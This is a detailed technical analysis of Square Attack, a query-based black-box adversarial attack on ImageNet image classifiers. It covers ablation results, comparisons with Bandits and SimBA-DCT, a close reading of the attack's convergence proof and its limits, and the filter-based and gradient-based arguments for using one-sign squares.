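|---|---|
| Two peaks with opposite signs (the full design) | 616 |
| One peak | 650 |
| Random signs | 1,050 |

Replacing the smooth pattern with random signs raises the average by 70%, which supports choosing a pattern in which neighbouring pixels change together.

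The evidence that the second peak helps is much weaker. Using one peak raises the average by only 34 queries, or 6%. Query counts for the full design vary widely, with a median of 170 and an average of 616, so their standard deviation is probably at least as large as the average. In a test on about 1,000 images, each average would have a sampling error of 20 queries or more, and chance could account for much of the gap. The second peak may help a little, but someone who wanted a simpler attack could leave it out with little loss of efficiency.

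The starting point also had little effect on the L2 attack, which typically needs a longer search and makes most of its queries after the initial grid. Under L-infinity, a good start can save a large share of the queries because the stripes sometimes fool a classifier on the first one.

### Results on ImageNet

The main comparison used three convolutional networks (Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN) and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The budget was ε = 5, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Square Attack used p = 0.1 for all three networks.

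The experiments compared the L2 version of Square Attack with Bandits and SimBA-DCT. Bandits, from *Prior Convictions*, estimates gradients and reuses earlier estimates. SimBA-DCT is the version of SimBA that adds or subtracts low-frequency cosine waves. The experiments left out SignHunter, which had done worse than Bandits under an L2 budget on ImageNet.

The table gives the query counts in two ways. The "own successes" columns cover every image that the given attack broke, while the "shared images" columns cover only the images that all three attacks broke.

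| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Average, own successes | Median, own successes | Average, shared images | Median, shared images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 660 | 536 | 368 |
| Inception v3 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 564 | 647 | 552 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 | 352 | 181 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 6.8% | 939 | 392 | 635 | 314 |
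| ResNet-50 | SimBA-DCT | 12.7% | 582 | 467 | 563 | 446 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 170 | 287 | 116 |
| VGG-16-BN | Bandits | 10.2% | 511 | 196 | 398 | 177 |
| VGG-16-BN | SimBA-DCT | 7.9% | 452 | 360 | 421 | 332 |
| VGG-16-BN | Square Attack | 0.8% | 377 | 109 | 217 | 80 |

Square Attack has the lowest failure rate on every network. On ResNet-50, it fails on about one image in 140, while Bandits fails on one in 15 and SimBA-DCT on one in 8. Its advantage over Bandits is much smaller on Inception v3, where it fails on 7.1% of images.

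On Inception v3, Square Attack breaks 92.9% of the images and SimBA-DCT only 64.5%, so their query counts need to be compared on the shared images. Over each attack's own successes, SimBA-DCT appears to need far fewer queries, 651 against 1,100.

The order reverses on the images that all three attacks broke, where Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 647. The failure rates imply that these shared images make up between 47.6% and 64.5% of the Inception images, so Square Attack needed somewhere between 1,900 and 2,800 queries on average for the other images it broke.

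For all three networks, Square Attack needs at least 1.5 times fewer queries on average than the better of its competitors on the shared images, and its median is at least two times lower. This comparison has its own bias because it includes only images that the weakest attack could break, so it measures speed on relatively easy images and not on hard ones.

Alternatively, one can count each failure as the full 10,000 queries, which is roughly what an attacker with that limit would use. On Inception v3, the average per image is then about 1,730 queries for Square Attack, 2,320 for Bandits and 3,970 for SimBA-DCT. On ResNet-50, the figures are about 680, 1,560 and 1,780. Square Attack also needs the fewest queries on VGG-16-BN, so its lead doesn't depend on which images one counts.

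Square Attack also leads early in the search, breaking more images than either competitor on all three networks within the first 200 queries. However, the test favours Square Attack over SimBA because it counts the images broken within a fixed and fairly generous limit on perturbation size. Square Attack perturbs the image by the full amount allowed from its first query, while SimBA tries to keep its perturbations small and uses much of the allowance only late in a run.

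### Targeted attacks

The L2 attack does worse in the targeted setting, where it has to produce one particular wrong class. In the paper's targeted test on ImageNet, it failed on 33.5% of images, while Bandits and SimBA-DCT failed on 24.5% and 25.5%. The published paper's abstract accordingly limits its claim, stating that the method beats earlier attacks "especially in the untargeted setting".

The erasure step may contribute to this result, although the test does not establish the cause. A targeted attack usually takes a longer search and a more elaborate perturbation, and each proposal must erase one window of that perturbation to fill another. Bandits and SimBA-DCT can add a small change without erasing a whole region. Testing a version of Square Attack that takes a little of the budget from across the image, instead of erasing one window, would help check this explanation.

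*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark, evaluated 29 query-based attacks under both norms, with and without a target class. It ranks Square Attack first among the score-based attacks that use random search. MCG and PRGF did better overall, but they also use surrogate models, which are networks the attacker has and can compute gradients from. The ranking combines all these settings, so Square Attack could rank first in its category and still be weak in targeted L2 attacks. The evidence for the L2 version is therefore strongest for untargeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks, although this version also did well on MNIST digit classifiers whose gradients mislead white-box attacks.

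## The convergence proof and what it covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a convergence theorem, Proposition 2 in their paper. It guarantees that random search on a smooth function with no constraints gets close to a point where the gradient is zero. It does not guarantee that the search finds an adversarial example, and it does not apply to the one-sign squares that the attack uses.

### What the theorem states

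Let g be the function to minimize, x_t the current point at step t, and δ_t the random change that the search proposes there. Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the inner product a₁b₁ + … + a_d b_d, ‖a‖ for Euclidean length, and E for an average over the random draws. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The function is L-smooth. It has a gradient ∇g everywhere, and between any two points the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between them.
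- The search can go anywhere, with no budget and no clipping.
- The updates average to zero: E δ_t = 0.
- The updates have a bounded second moment: E‖δ_t‖² ≤ γ_t²C.
- The updates meet the inner-product condition: E|⟨δ_t, v⟩| ≥ C̃γ_t‖v‖ for every direction v.

Here γ_t is the step size, and C and C̃ are positive constants. The inner-product condition ensures that no direction is perpendicular to all the updates. If the gradient were perpendicular to all of them, no proposal would change g to first order.

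For a run with step size γ_t = γ/√T, the theorem gives

min E‖∇g(x_t)‖ ≤ 2/(γC̃√T) · ( g(x₀) − E g(x_{T+1}) + γ²CL/2 ),

where the minimum is over the steps t = 0, …, T. If g has a lower bound, the bracket cannot grow without limit, so the right-hand side shrinks like 1/√T. Halving the guaranteed gradient takes four times as many steps.

### The proof

Smoothness limits how far g can depart from its linear approximation:

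g(x_t + δ_t) ≤ g(x_t) + ⟨∇g(x_t), δ_t⟩ + (L/2)‖δ_t‖².

Let a be the sum of the last two terms. The search keeps the better of the two points, so g(x_{t+1}) ≤ g(x_t) + min{0, a}.

The next step replaces the minimum with an absolute value, using min{0, a} = (a − |a|)/2. For a = −4 this gives −4, and for a = 4 it gives 0. Writing ∇g for the gradient at x_t and dropping the subscript of δ_t,

g(x_{t+1}) ≤ g(x_t) + ½⟨∇g, δ⟩ + (L/4)‖δ‖² − ½|⟨∇g, δ⟩ + (L/2)‖δ‖²|.

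The triangle inequality, in the form |p + q| ≥ |p| − |q|, splits the last term at the cost of another (L/4)‖δ‖²:

g(x_{t+1}) ≤ g(x_t) + ½⟨∇g, δ⟩ − ½|⟨∇g, δ⟩| + (L/2)‖δ‖².

Now average over the random draws. The term ½⟨∇g, δ⟩ disappears because the updates average to zero. The inner-product condition, with v = ∇g, and the bound on the second moment take care of the other two terms:

E g(x_{t+1}) ≤ E g(x_t) − (C̃γ_t/2)·E‖∇g(x_t)‖ + LCγ_t²/2.

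The expected gain is proportional to the step size and the penalty for curvature to its square, so the gain wins if the steps are short enough. Solving for the gradient gives

E‖∇g(x_t)‖ ≤ 2/(C̃γ_t) · ( E g(x_t) − E g(x_{t+1}) + LCγ_t²/2 ).

The last step is to add these inequalities for t = 0 to T, with the same step size throughout. Each E g(x_t) cancels against its neighbour, which leaves only the first and last values of g. The smallest gradient cannot exceed the average, so

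min E‖∇g(x_t)‖ ≤ 2( g(x₀) − E g(x_{T+1}) ) / ( C̃γ_t(T+1) ) + LCγ_t/C̃.

Setting γ_t = γ/√T gives the theorem. (The printed proof counts T curvature terms where there are T + 1, which does not affect the result.)

### A small gradient is not a misclassification

A point with zero gradient, called a stationary point, can be a minimum, a saddle point or part of a flat region. Andriushchenko and colleagues remark that one cannot hope for much more in non-convex optimization without stronger assumptions.

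An attack succeeds when the margin is negative, regardless of the size of the gradient. A search can reach a stationary point where the margin is 0.4, so the classifier is still correct, and no small change reduces the margin to first order. The gradient can also be large at an adversarial example.

Suppose a defence masks gradients by flattening the scores around every photograph, so that the gradient is almost zero at the starting image. The minimum in the theorem includes t = 0, so the starting image already satisfies the guarantee, even if the search never accepts a square.

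### One-sign squares miss some directions

Take squares two pixels wide and a direction v that alternates like a chessboard:

```
+1  −1  +1  −1
−1  +1  −1  +1
+1  −1  +1  −1
−1  +1  −1  +1
```

Every 2×2 window contains two entries of +1 and two of −1. A one-sign square multiplies all four by the same number within a channel, so the products cancel. The inner product ⟨δ, v⟩ is therefore zero for every position and colour of the square, and the condition fails.

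The formula for this argument in the paper's supplement contains a misprint. It sets the entry in row k and column l to (−1)^(kl), which is −1 only where k and l are both odd. Each 2×2 window then has three entries of +1 and one of −1, which add up to 2. The exponent should be k + l, which produces the chessboard and the zero sum given in the supplement.

The chessboard is orthogonal to every one-sign square only when the side is even, since a 3×3 window of it adds up to 1 or −1. But for any side h ≥ 2, some non-zero direction is orthogonal to all one-sign squares. A direction has this property if its entries add up to zero in every h×h window of each channel. That gives (w − h + 1)² linear equations per channel for w² unknowns, and with fewer equations than unknowns, a non-zero solution always exists.

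Squares 50 pixels wide in a 224×224 image give 30,625 equations in 50,176 unknowns, so they miss at least 19,551 independent directions in each channel. Squares 3 pixels wide, the smallest in an ImageNet run, miss at least 892.

Single-pixel squares meet the condition, and the original schedule reaches them at the end of a CIFAR-10 run. Even then, the search misses directions confined to the bottom row and right-hand column, because squares in the released code never cover those pixels.

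The real attack can also stall because its proposals miss a direction, at least in an artificial case. Suppose a classifier's margin is a linear function with a chessboard gradient, and every value in the image has room to move by ε. The first squares in an ImageNet run are 50 pixels wide. A one-colour square of that size contributes nothing to the margin, and neither do the stripes it replaces, because a stripe has one colour all the way down while the chessboard alternates. Every proposal therefore leaves the margin unchanged, and the attack rejects them all until the schedule moves on to squares 35 pixels wide.

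A real network's gradient is unlikely to lie entirely in the missed directions. The proof uses the inner-product condition only with v equal to the gradient at points the search visits, so it would also work for one-sign squares if those gradients always had a large enough inner product with the squares. Nobody can read that off the algorithm, because it depends on the network. (The argument for equal signs in the same paper assumes gradients that are roughly constant over blocks of pixels.)

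### The variant that meets the condition

The theorem does apply to per-pixel-sign squares, in which every pixel and channel gets its own random sign. The proof needs two standard inequalities.

Khintchine's inequality states that for fixed numbers a₁, …, a_n and independent random signs ρ₁, …, ρ_n, the average of |ρ₁a₁ + … + ρ_n a_n| is at least ‖a‖/√2. The constant 1/√2 is the best possible, because for a = (1, 1) the sum is ±2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its absolute value averages 1, which equals ‖a‖/√2.

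Fix the position of the square, and let V be the direction v with every entry outside the square set to zero. The update is ±2ε at each entry inside, so averaging over the signs gives

E|⟨δ, v⟩| ≥ (2ε/√2)·‖V‖ = √2·ε·‖V‖.

The position is random too, and Jensen's inequality deals with that. It implies that the average length of a random vector is at least the length of its average. Each pixel falls inside the square with probability h²/w², so the average of V is (h²/w²)·v, and therefore

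E|⟨δ, v⟩| ≥ √2·ε·(h²/w²)·‖v‖.

The second moment needs no inequality. The square contains ch² values and each moves by 2ε, so ‖δ‖² is always 4cε²h².

This proof relies on squares that wrap around the image, so any part of a square that extends past the right edge appears on the left. Without wrapping, the condition would still hold, but squares would rarely cover the corners. For squares 50 pixels wide and a direction concentrated on a corner pixel, the inner product would be about 1,500 times smaller than with wrapping.

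The convergence proof covers a variant of Square Attack that chooses a sign separately for each pixel in a square. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments, this variant needed more queries than the version people run, which gives all pixels in a square the same sign.

### The changes never get smaller

The theorem also requires shorter steps in longer runs, which the attack doesn't take. Its squares shrink, but each one can still change a value by 2ε. For a single run, one can choose γ so that the theorem's step size, γ/√T, matches the attack's actual step, but γ must then grow with √T. The paper does not derive the consequences, but they follow from its inequalities.

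With a fixed step, the bound before the final substitution has two terms. The first falls as the run gets longer, and the second, LCγ_t/C̃, stays. For per-pixel-sign squares at full amplitude, the second term is

L · 4cε²h² / ( √2·ε·h²/w² ) = 2√2·L·ε·cw² = 2√2·L·ε·d.

The side h cancels, so smaller squares do not lower this floor. They do make shorter updates, with the length falling from about 8.7 for the first squares to 0.5 for the last in an ImageNet run with ε = 0.05, but the gradient term in the bound shrinks in the same proportion.

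The floor is much larger than the amount the gradient can vary among the images the attacker may use. Two images within the L-infinity budget are at most 2ε√d apart, so their gradients differ by at most 2Lε√d. The floor is √(2d) times this bound, which is a factor of about 549 for a 224×224 colour image and about 78 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The guarantee is then nearly vacuous. If the gradient at the starting image is below the floor, the guarantee holds before the search begins. If it is above the floor by more than 2Lε√d, no permitted image can have a gradient as small as the floor. The search could lower the gradient to the floor only if the starting gradient were in the narrow range between the floor and 2Lε√d above it.

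### The worst-case number of steps

Suppose an attacker did shrink the amplitude as the theorem requires. With the best choice of γ, bringing the expected gradient below a target τ takes at most about

T = 8L·( g(x₀) − g_min )/τ² · C/C̃²

steps, where g_min is a lower bound on g. Only the last factor depends on how the search draws its updates. For per-pixel-sign squares, C/C̃² is 2c·w⁴/h². For directions drawn uniformly from a sphere, as in Rastrigin's original method, it is about πd/2. The table gives both for a 224×224 colour image.

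| Updates | C/C̃² |
|---|---|
| Directions on a sphere | 236,000 |
| Per-pixel-sign squares, whole image | 301,000 |
| Per-pixel-sign squares, 50 pixels wide | 6.0 million |
| Per-pixel-sign squares, 18 pixels wide | 47 million |
| Per-pixel-sign squares, 3 pixels wide | 1.7 billion |

Larger squares are better by this measure, but the sphere is better than squares of any size, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer squares.

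The large numbers come from an unfavourable case in which the gradient is concentrated on a single pixel, which a small square rarely covers. When the gradient is spread evenly over the image, the same calculation gives about πd/2 for squares of any size, about the same as for the sphere. Any advantage squares have must come from a property of networks or their gradients that the theorem does not use.

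### Clipping and kinks

The proof requires the updates to average to zero, and clipping violates this requirement. When a square covers a value at the top of its permitted range, the value either stays there or moves to the bottom, an average change of −ε. The term ½⟨∇g, δ⟩ then no longer disappears.

The conclusion that the search comes near a stationary point is false when there is a budget. In the earlier example of a linear margin with gradient (0.3, −0.1, 0.02), the best permitted change is a corner of the cube. The gradient has a length of about 0.32 there and everywhere else, so a search can find the best change without coming near a stationary point. With constraints, a suitable goal is a point from which no permitted direction lowers the loss to first order. The paper notes only that constrained non-convex problems are notoriously harder.

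The smoothness assumption excludes most of the networks in the experiments. Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN all use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so no value of L satisfies the assumption. Andriushchenko and colleagues name softplus and swish as smooth alternatives. Even with those, the margin subtracts the highest score among the wrong classes, so it has a kink wherever two wrong classes tie for the highest score. The cross-entropy loss they use for targeted attacks has no such kink.

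If the loss has a kink, a search can get stuck even when its updates meet every other assumption. Suppose the loss is 3|a − b| + a + b, where a and b are two pixel values measured from the current image. Lowering both by 0.01 reduces the loss by 0.02, but lowering only one by 0.01 increases the loss by 0.02, and raising only one by 0.01 increases it by 0.04. A search that changes one value at a time, up or down, satisfies the inner-product condition but never leaves this image, however short its steps.

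Proofs for functions with kinks therefore need stronger assumptions about the search directions and reach weaker conclusions. *Revisiting Theoretical Guarantees of Direct-Search Methods* (Dzahini, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that compare function values without estimating gradients. In the basic theorem for Lipschitz functions, whose slope is bounded but may jump, the search leads to a Clarke stationary point, where no direction gives a definite rate of decrease from all nearby points. The theorem requires the search directions to become dense, meaning that they come arbitrarily close to every possible direction. Square Attack's directions never become dense because it has a finite list of positions, sizes and signs.

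### Stochastic Three Points and later theory

A few months before Square Attack appeared, Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik (2019) published a closely related theorem in *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization*. Their search draws a random direction s and moves to whichever of x, x + αs and x − αs has the lowest function value. They require almost the same inner-product condition, E|⟨s, v⟩| ≥ μ‖v‖, but let the norm of v depend on the distribution of s.

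Testing both signs makes the zero-average assumption unnecessary, because one of the two candidates always points downhill unless s is perpendicular to the gradient. It also takes two new queries per step, while Square Attack takes one. When the directions have unit length, the expected decrease per step is at least αμ‖∇f‖ − Lα²/2. If an update and its negative are equally likely, as they are for squares, one can skip the triangle inequality in Proposition 2, which halves the curvature term. The two methods then have the same guaranteed progress per query.

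Bergou and colleagues also analyze fixed steps directly. Their guarantee of an expected gradient below τ requires a step α shorter than 2μτ/L, so a search with a given step has no guarantee for targets below Lα/(2μ). With the constants for per-pixel-sign squares, this limit is √2·L·ε·d, which is half the floor from Proposition 2 but still 274 times the largest possible change in the gradient within an ImageNet budget.

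For directions on a sphere, their method needs on the order of d/τ² evaluations, while the best known bounds for deterministic versions grow with d². (They give the sphere's constant μ as about 1/√(2πd), but the correct value for large d is √(2/(πd)), which is twice as large and leads to the πd/2 above.) Like Proposition 2, their result concerns the point in the run with the smallest gradient, not the last point. They partly address this by noting that the loss never rises in any search of this kind, so the final point's loss is no higher than that of the point with the small gradient.

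Later work removed that weakness only for steps that shrink. In *On the Almost Sure Convergence of the Stochastic Three Points Algorithm*, El Bakkali El Kadi and Saadi (2025) proved that the gradient at the last point tends to zero with probability 1. The proof requires the step sizes to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum, as with steps proportional to 1/t^0.75. It doesn't cover a constant amplitude, because the sum of the squares would be infinite.

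Other papers relax the assumptions about the function. *Minibatch Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization* (Boucherouite, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2022) allows approximate function values, which means a fixed step must stay between a lower and an upper limit. *Stochastic Optimization with Random Search* (Chayti, El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues, 2025) lets the smoothness constant grow with the size of the gradient. Its bound for a constant step η still contains a term proportional to η that does not shrink as the run gets longer.

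Shrinking the steps does not guarantee convergence either. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Non-convergence Analysis of Probabilistic Direct Search*, studied searches that lengthen the step after a success and shorten it after a failure. In one test, they minimized x² + y² from the point (−10, 0), trying two random directions per iteration. The search multiplied the step by 1.5 after a success and divided it by 4 when neither direction worked. Many of the 10,000 runs ended far from the minimum because the steps had become tiny too early.

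When the search draws directions from a sphere, the number it draws per iteration must exceed a threshold, which was about 2.14 in that test. Huang and Zhang proved that below the threshold the search has a positive probability of never reaching a minimum, even on convex functions. With one direction per iteration, as in Square Attack, their formula requires each success to lengthen the step by a larger factor than each failure shortens it. An attacker who halved the amplitude after every rejected square and never raised it again would not meet this requirement, assuming that squares behave like directions on a sphere.

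Results also exist for constrained problems, but they cover different algorithms. *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization* (2022) assumes a smooth objective and drives the step size to zero. *Direct search for stochastic optimization in random subspaces* (2024) introduces a family of constrained searches that converge to Clarke stationary points, and their step sizes also tend to zero.

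*Zeroth-Order Methods for Stochastic Nonconvex Nonsmooth Composite Optimization* (2025) comes closest to the attacker's problem. It covers functions with kinks on any convex, bounded and closed set, such as the set of images within an L-infinity budget. But its method estimates gradients and projects after each step, while Square Attack accepts or rejects a proposal. The paper improves on an earlier bound that grows with d^1.5, which is about 58 million for an ImageNet photograph. None of these theorems covers one-sign squares with clipping and a fixed amplitude.

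### A weaker guarantee for the real attack

Algorithm 2 as printed, with its clipping and fixed amplitude, is guaranteed to accept only finitely many squares for any loss, smooth or not. After the initial stripes, every value in the image is at one of the two ends of its permitted range, so the attack can reach only finitely many images. It accepts a square only if the loss falls, so it never returns to an earlier image.

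Suppose that the attack keeps drawing squares of its final size without a query limit. Unless it succeeds first, it must eventually accept a last square. After that it will, with probability 1, try every position and colour, and none of them can lower the loss. So the attack ends either with an adversarial example or with an image that no single square of that size can improve.

Real runs stop long before the convergence guarantee applies. A 224×224 colour image has 394,272 possible squares 3 pixels wide, and a run of 10,000 queries tries about 2,000 of them. The guarantee would be weak even if they ran long enough. For the chessboard margin and squares two pixels wide, no single square can improve the initial striped image, even though the classifier may still label it correctly.

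## Why squares of one colour: the theoretical arguments

The convergence theorem gives no reason to prefer squares, so Andriushchenko and colleagues offer two other arguments for their L-infinity updates. The first uses the filters of a convolutional network to explain the shape of the update, and the second uses the gradient to explain why all the pixels in a square get the same sign. Both arguments are heuristic, and neither proves that the attack needs fewer queries.

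### Filters and the shape of the update

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the s×s pixels under the filter by the matching weights and adds up the products to get an activation, which later layers process. The first-layer filters are 3×3 in VGG-16-BN and 7×7 in ResNet-50.

Convolution is linear, so an update δ changes an activation by the sum of δᵢⱼwᵢⱼ over the s×s window under the filter. If no pixel moves by more than ε, the change is at most ε times the sum of |wᵢⱼ| over the pixels that the update covers. (The attack's updates can move a pixel by 2ε, which doubles the bound for every shape.) The bound is largest, at ε·Σ|w|, when the update covers the whole window. The attacker doesn't know the weights, so by this argument the best shape is the one that contains the most complete s×s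 windows.

Proposition 3 identifies that shape. For a fixed area of k pixels, with k at least s², no shape built from whole pixels contains more windows than a square, or the nearest thing to a square that k allows. An a×b rectangle contains (a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) windows. With 36 pixels and 3×3 filters, the counts are:

| Shape | Calculation | Complete windows |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 4 × 4 | 16 |
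| 4×9 | 2 × 7 | 14 |
| 3×12 | 1 × 10 | 10 |
| 2×18 | too narrow | 0 |

If k is not a perfect square, let a be √k rounded down, b be k/a rounded down, and r = k − ab the number of pixels left over. The maximum is then

(a − s + 1)(b − s + 1) + max(r − s + 1, 0).

With 40 pixels, this gives a 6×6 square plus a partial row of four pixels, which adds two windows for a total of 18. A 5×8 rectangle also contains 18 windows, so the best shape is not always unique.

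The published proof grows the shape from a single s×s window. A new row along a side of length a uses a pixels and adds a − s + 1 windows, which is s − 1 fewer windows than pixels. This difference is a smaller share of a longer row, so the best choice is to add each row along the longer side, which keeps the shape close to a square.

This greedy argument leaves open whether a shape that starts badly could end up better, but a direct count rules that out. Mark the top left pixel of every window in the shape, and suppose the N marks occupy R rows and C columns. The windows extend s − 1 pixels to the right of the last mark in each row, which adds at least (s − 1)R pixels. The pattern now occupies at least C + s − 1 columns, and extending each of them downwards adds another s − 1 pixels. The area is therefore at least

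N + (s − 1)(R + C) + (s − 1)².

The marks fit into R rows and C columns, so R·C is at least N, and R + C is smallest when R and C are nearly equal. For 16 windows of 3×3, R + C is at least 8, so the area is at least 16 + 16 + 4 = 36 pixels. Seventeen windows would need at least 39 pixels.

### What the window count leaves out

At the sizes the attack uses, a square contains far more 3×3 windows than the same number of scattered pixels, but only slightly more than a moderately elongated rectangle of the same area. A 50×50 square contains 2,304 of these windows, and a 25×100 rectangle contains 2,254, or 2% fewer. If the attack scattered the same 2,500 pixels at random over a 224×224 image, they would completely cover any given window with a probability of about two in a trillion.

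The proposition also requires the square to be at least as large as the filter. In a full ImageNet run against ResNet-50, this stops being true at iteration 4,000, when the squares shrink to 6 pixels wide and become smaller than the 7×7 filter.

A more serious problem is that reaching the bound Σ|w| requires the sign of each pixel's change to match the sign of its weight. A square of one colour changes the activation by only ε·|Σw|. If all the weights have the same sign, as in a filter that detects bright spots, the two are equal. But many filters detect edges by subtracting one side of the window from the other:

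```
−1   0  +1
−1   0  +1
−1   0  +1
```

For this filter, Σ|w| is 6 and Σw is 0. Suppose a 6×6 square raises every pixel by ε and leaves the rest of the image alone. As the filter moves from left to right across the middle of the square, its activation changes by

+3ε, +3ε, 0, 0, 0, 0, −3ε, −3ε.

The filter responds only at the square's left and right borders, so its activation does not change in any of the 16 windows that Proposition 3 counts. A strip 2 pixels wide and 18 high contains no complete window, but it changes the filter's activation at 80 positions, compared with 32 for the square.

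In an actual run, the new square overwrites earlier changes, so this filter's activations inside the square return to their values on the original photograph, apart from the effects of clipping.

The attack's starting stripes suit this filter much better. Two columns two pixels apart have opposite signs half the time, and the activation then changes by the full 6ε. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the stripes because they found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to them. That observation is consistent with edge filters but does not support the argument for solid squares.

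Filters that sum exactly to zero are an extreme case. *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (2015) examined seven first-layer filters of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and found that they pass low and middle frequencies as well as high ones. Such filters would probably respond to some extent inside a one-colour square. Colour also helps, because the square has a separate sign in each channel. For example, a filter that adds up red and subtracts green reaches its bound when the square raises red and lowers green.

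Even so, the filter argument cannot explain why pixels within a channel should share a sign. In the proposition's one-channel setting, nine random signs have at least a 2 in 512 chance of all matching, or all opposing, the signs of a 3×3 filter. A square 50 pixels wide with a random sign for each pixel contains 2,304 3×3 windows, so on average about nine of them reach the full bound. The proposition's criterion for an update is the largest change in any activation, and by that criterion random signs almost always do at least as well as a single colour.

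A large change in the first layer also does not necessarily lower the margin, because later layers combine many activations and the changes may cancel out or raise the score of the true class. Proposition 3 is about the number of windows in one layer and does not bound the loss.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran the attack on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters use pixels that are spaced apart. The attack succeeded on every image, averaging 48 to 86 queries depending on the network. But these networks use dilation only in their later layers, so the result does not test the argument about first-layer filters.

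### Equal signs and the gradient

The case for equal signs depends on the gradient. To first order, an update δ changes the margin by ⟨δ, g⟩, where g is the margin's gradient. A random update is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it, so a useful measure is the average size of the change, E|⟨δ, g⟩|. (The proof's inner-product condition puts a lower limit on the same quantity.)

Suppose a greyscale square covers a block of h×h pixels where every entry of the gradient is 1. A one-sign square moves every pixel by 2ε in the same direction, so its inner product with the gradient has size 2εh². In a per-pixel-sign square, the pixels' contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has an average size of about 1.6εh. With h = 50, the one-sign square gives 5,000ε and the per-pixel-sign square about 80ε, a factor of about 63.

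The entries don't have to be equal, as long as they have the same sign. Let V be the part of the gradient inside the block. The one-sign square adds up the absolute values of all the entries, which is the L1 norm:

E|⟨δ, V⟩| = 2ε·‖V‖₁.

For the per-pixel-sign square, the lower limit from the convergence proof still holds, and a standard bound gives an upper one:

√2·ε·‖V‖₂ ≤ E|⟨δ, V⟩| ≤ 2ε·‖V‖₂.

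For a 2×2 block with gradient entries 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the L1 norm is 0.8, so a one-sign square gives 1.6ε. The per-pixel-sign square gives 0.7ε on average over all 16 combinations of signs. This average lies between the limits of 0.6ε and 0.85ε that follow from the block's L2 norm of 0.42.

The advantage depends on how evenly the gradient is spread. For a block of h² entries, the L1 norm is h times the L2 norm if all the entries have the same size, but the two norms are equal if only one entry is nonzero. Ilyas and colleagues examined Inception v3's gradients on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and found no significant sparsity, whether they expressed the gradients in pixels, wavelets or principal components. This supports the assumption of an evenly spread gradient, although it does not show that neighbouring entries share a sign.

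### From a larger inner product to fewer steps

Now divide a greyscale image w pixels wide into (w/h)² blocks, each with a gradient of constant sign, and let the attack choose one block at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the average inner product is

2ε·(h²/w²)·‖g‖₁ for a one-sign square, and at most 2ε·(h/w)·‖g‖₂ for a per-pixel-sign square.

If the gradient has the same size at every pixel, ‖g‖₁ equals w·‖g‖₂, so the one-sign value becomes 2ε·(h²/w)·‖g‖₂, which is at least h times the per-pixel-sign value.

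The convergence theorem's bound on the number of steps is proportional to C/C̃², where C measures the squared length of the update and C̃ measures the size of its inner product with the gradient. Both kinds of square change the same number of pixels by the same amount, so C is the same for both. C̃ is about h times larger for the one-sign square, so its bound is smaller by a factor of about h².

With h = 50 and w = 224, C/C̃² is about 20 for one-sign squares and 78,800 for per-pixel-sign squares. The first number is (w/h)², the number of h × h blocks in the image, so under these assumptions the search works with about 20 blocks instead of 50,176 separate pixels.

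The measured benefit is far smaller. Equal signs reduced the average number of queries on ResNet-50 by a factor of about 2.1. The calculation makes several favourable assumptions, including that the square lands exactly on a block. If the square can land anywhere and neighbouring blocks have independent signs, it usually overlaps four blocks, whose contributions partly cancel, and the root-mean-square inner product falls by a third.

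It matters more if the blocks are smaller than the square. If the gradient keeps its sign only over blocks b pixels wide, a one-sign square of much larger width h covers many blocks with different signs. Its advantage in the inner product is then about b instead of h. If b is 1, meaning that neighbouring signs are unrelated, the advantage disappears.

Even a slight tendency towards one sign among the gradient entries is enough to help a large one-sign square considerably. If 55% of the 2,500 entries under a square are +1 and 45% are −1, a one-sign square has an inner product of 500ε, compared with about 80ε for a per-pixel-sign square.

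### How well researchers have measured the premise

Andriushchenko and colleagues assume that gradients are often approximately constant over blocks of pixels. They cite the Bandits paper, in which Ilyas and colleagues expected nearby gradient values to be similar, as nearby pixels in photographs tend to be. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradient of each of 5,000 ImageNet images into tiles k pixels wide and replaced every value with the average of its tile. They then measured the cosine similarity between the averaged and original gradients, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

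The equal-sign argument depends on this number. If the similarity is q for tiles of width h, a one-sign square placed on a random tile has a root-mean-square inner product q·h times that of a per-pixel-sign square. This advantage is h, as before, when the gradient is constant (q = 1), and it disappears when the pixels are unrelated (q is about 1/h). A similarity of 0.4 at a width of 25 would make the inner product 10 times larger and the bound on steps 100 times smaller.

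Ilyas and colleagues describe the similarity as "relatively high" even for large tiles, but they report it only as a curve averaged over images, which cannot show how many photographs have gradients that vary too much for the argument to work. Their plot also stops at tile widths of about 25 pixels, so it does not cover the larger squares that Square Attack uses in its first 50 iterations on ImageNet.

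Ilyas and colleagues searched over settings for their own attack and chose tiles only 6 pixels wide. Wider tiles would have left fewer values to estimate, so this choice suggests that the loss of detail soon outweighed that benefit. Square Attack may tolerate larger squares, though, because smaller ones can correct them later.

In *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020) also measured how strongly gradient values correlate with their neighbours, over even shorter distances, using windows of 9×9 and 11×11 pixels. They found "substantial" correlation both for 50 ImageNet images on VGG-16-BN and for 100 handwritten digits on a small network. This supports the premise for nearby pixels, but the windows are too small to test it for pixels 20 or 50 apart.

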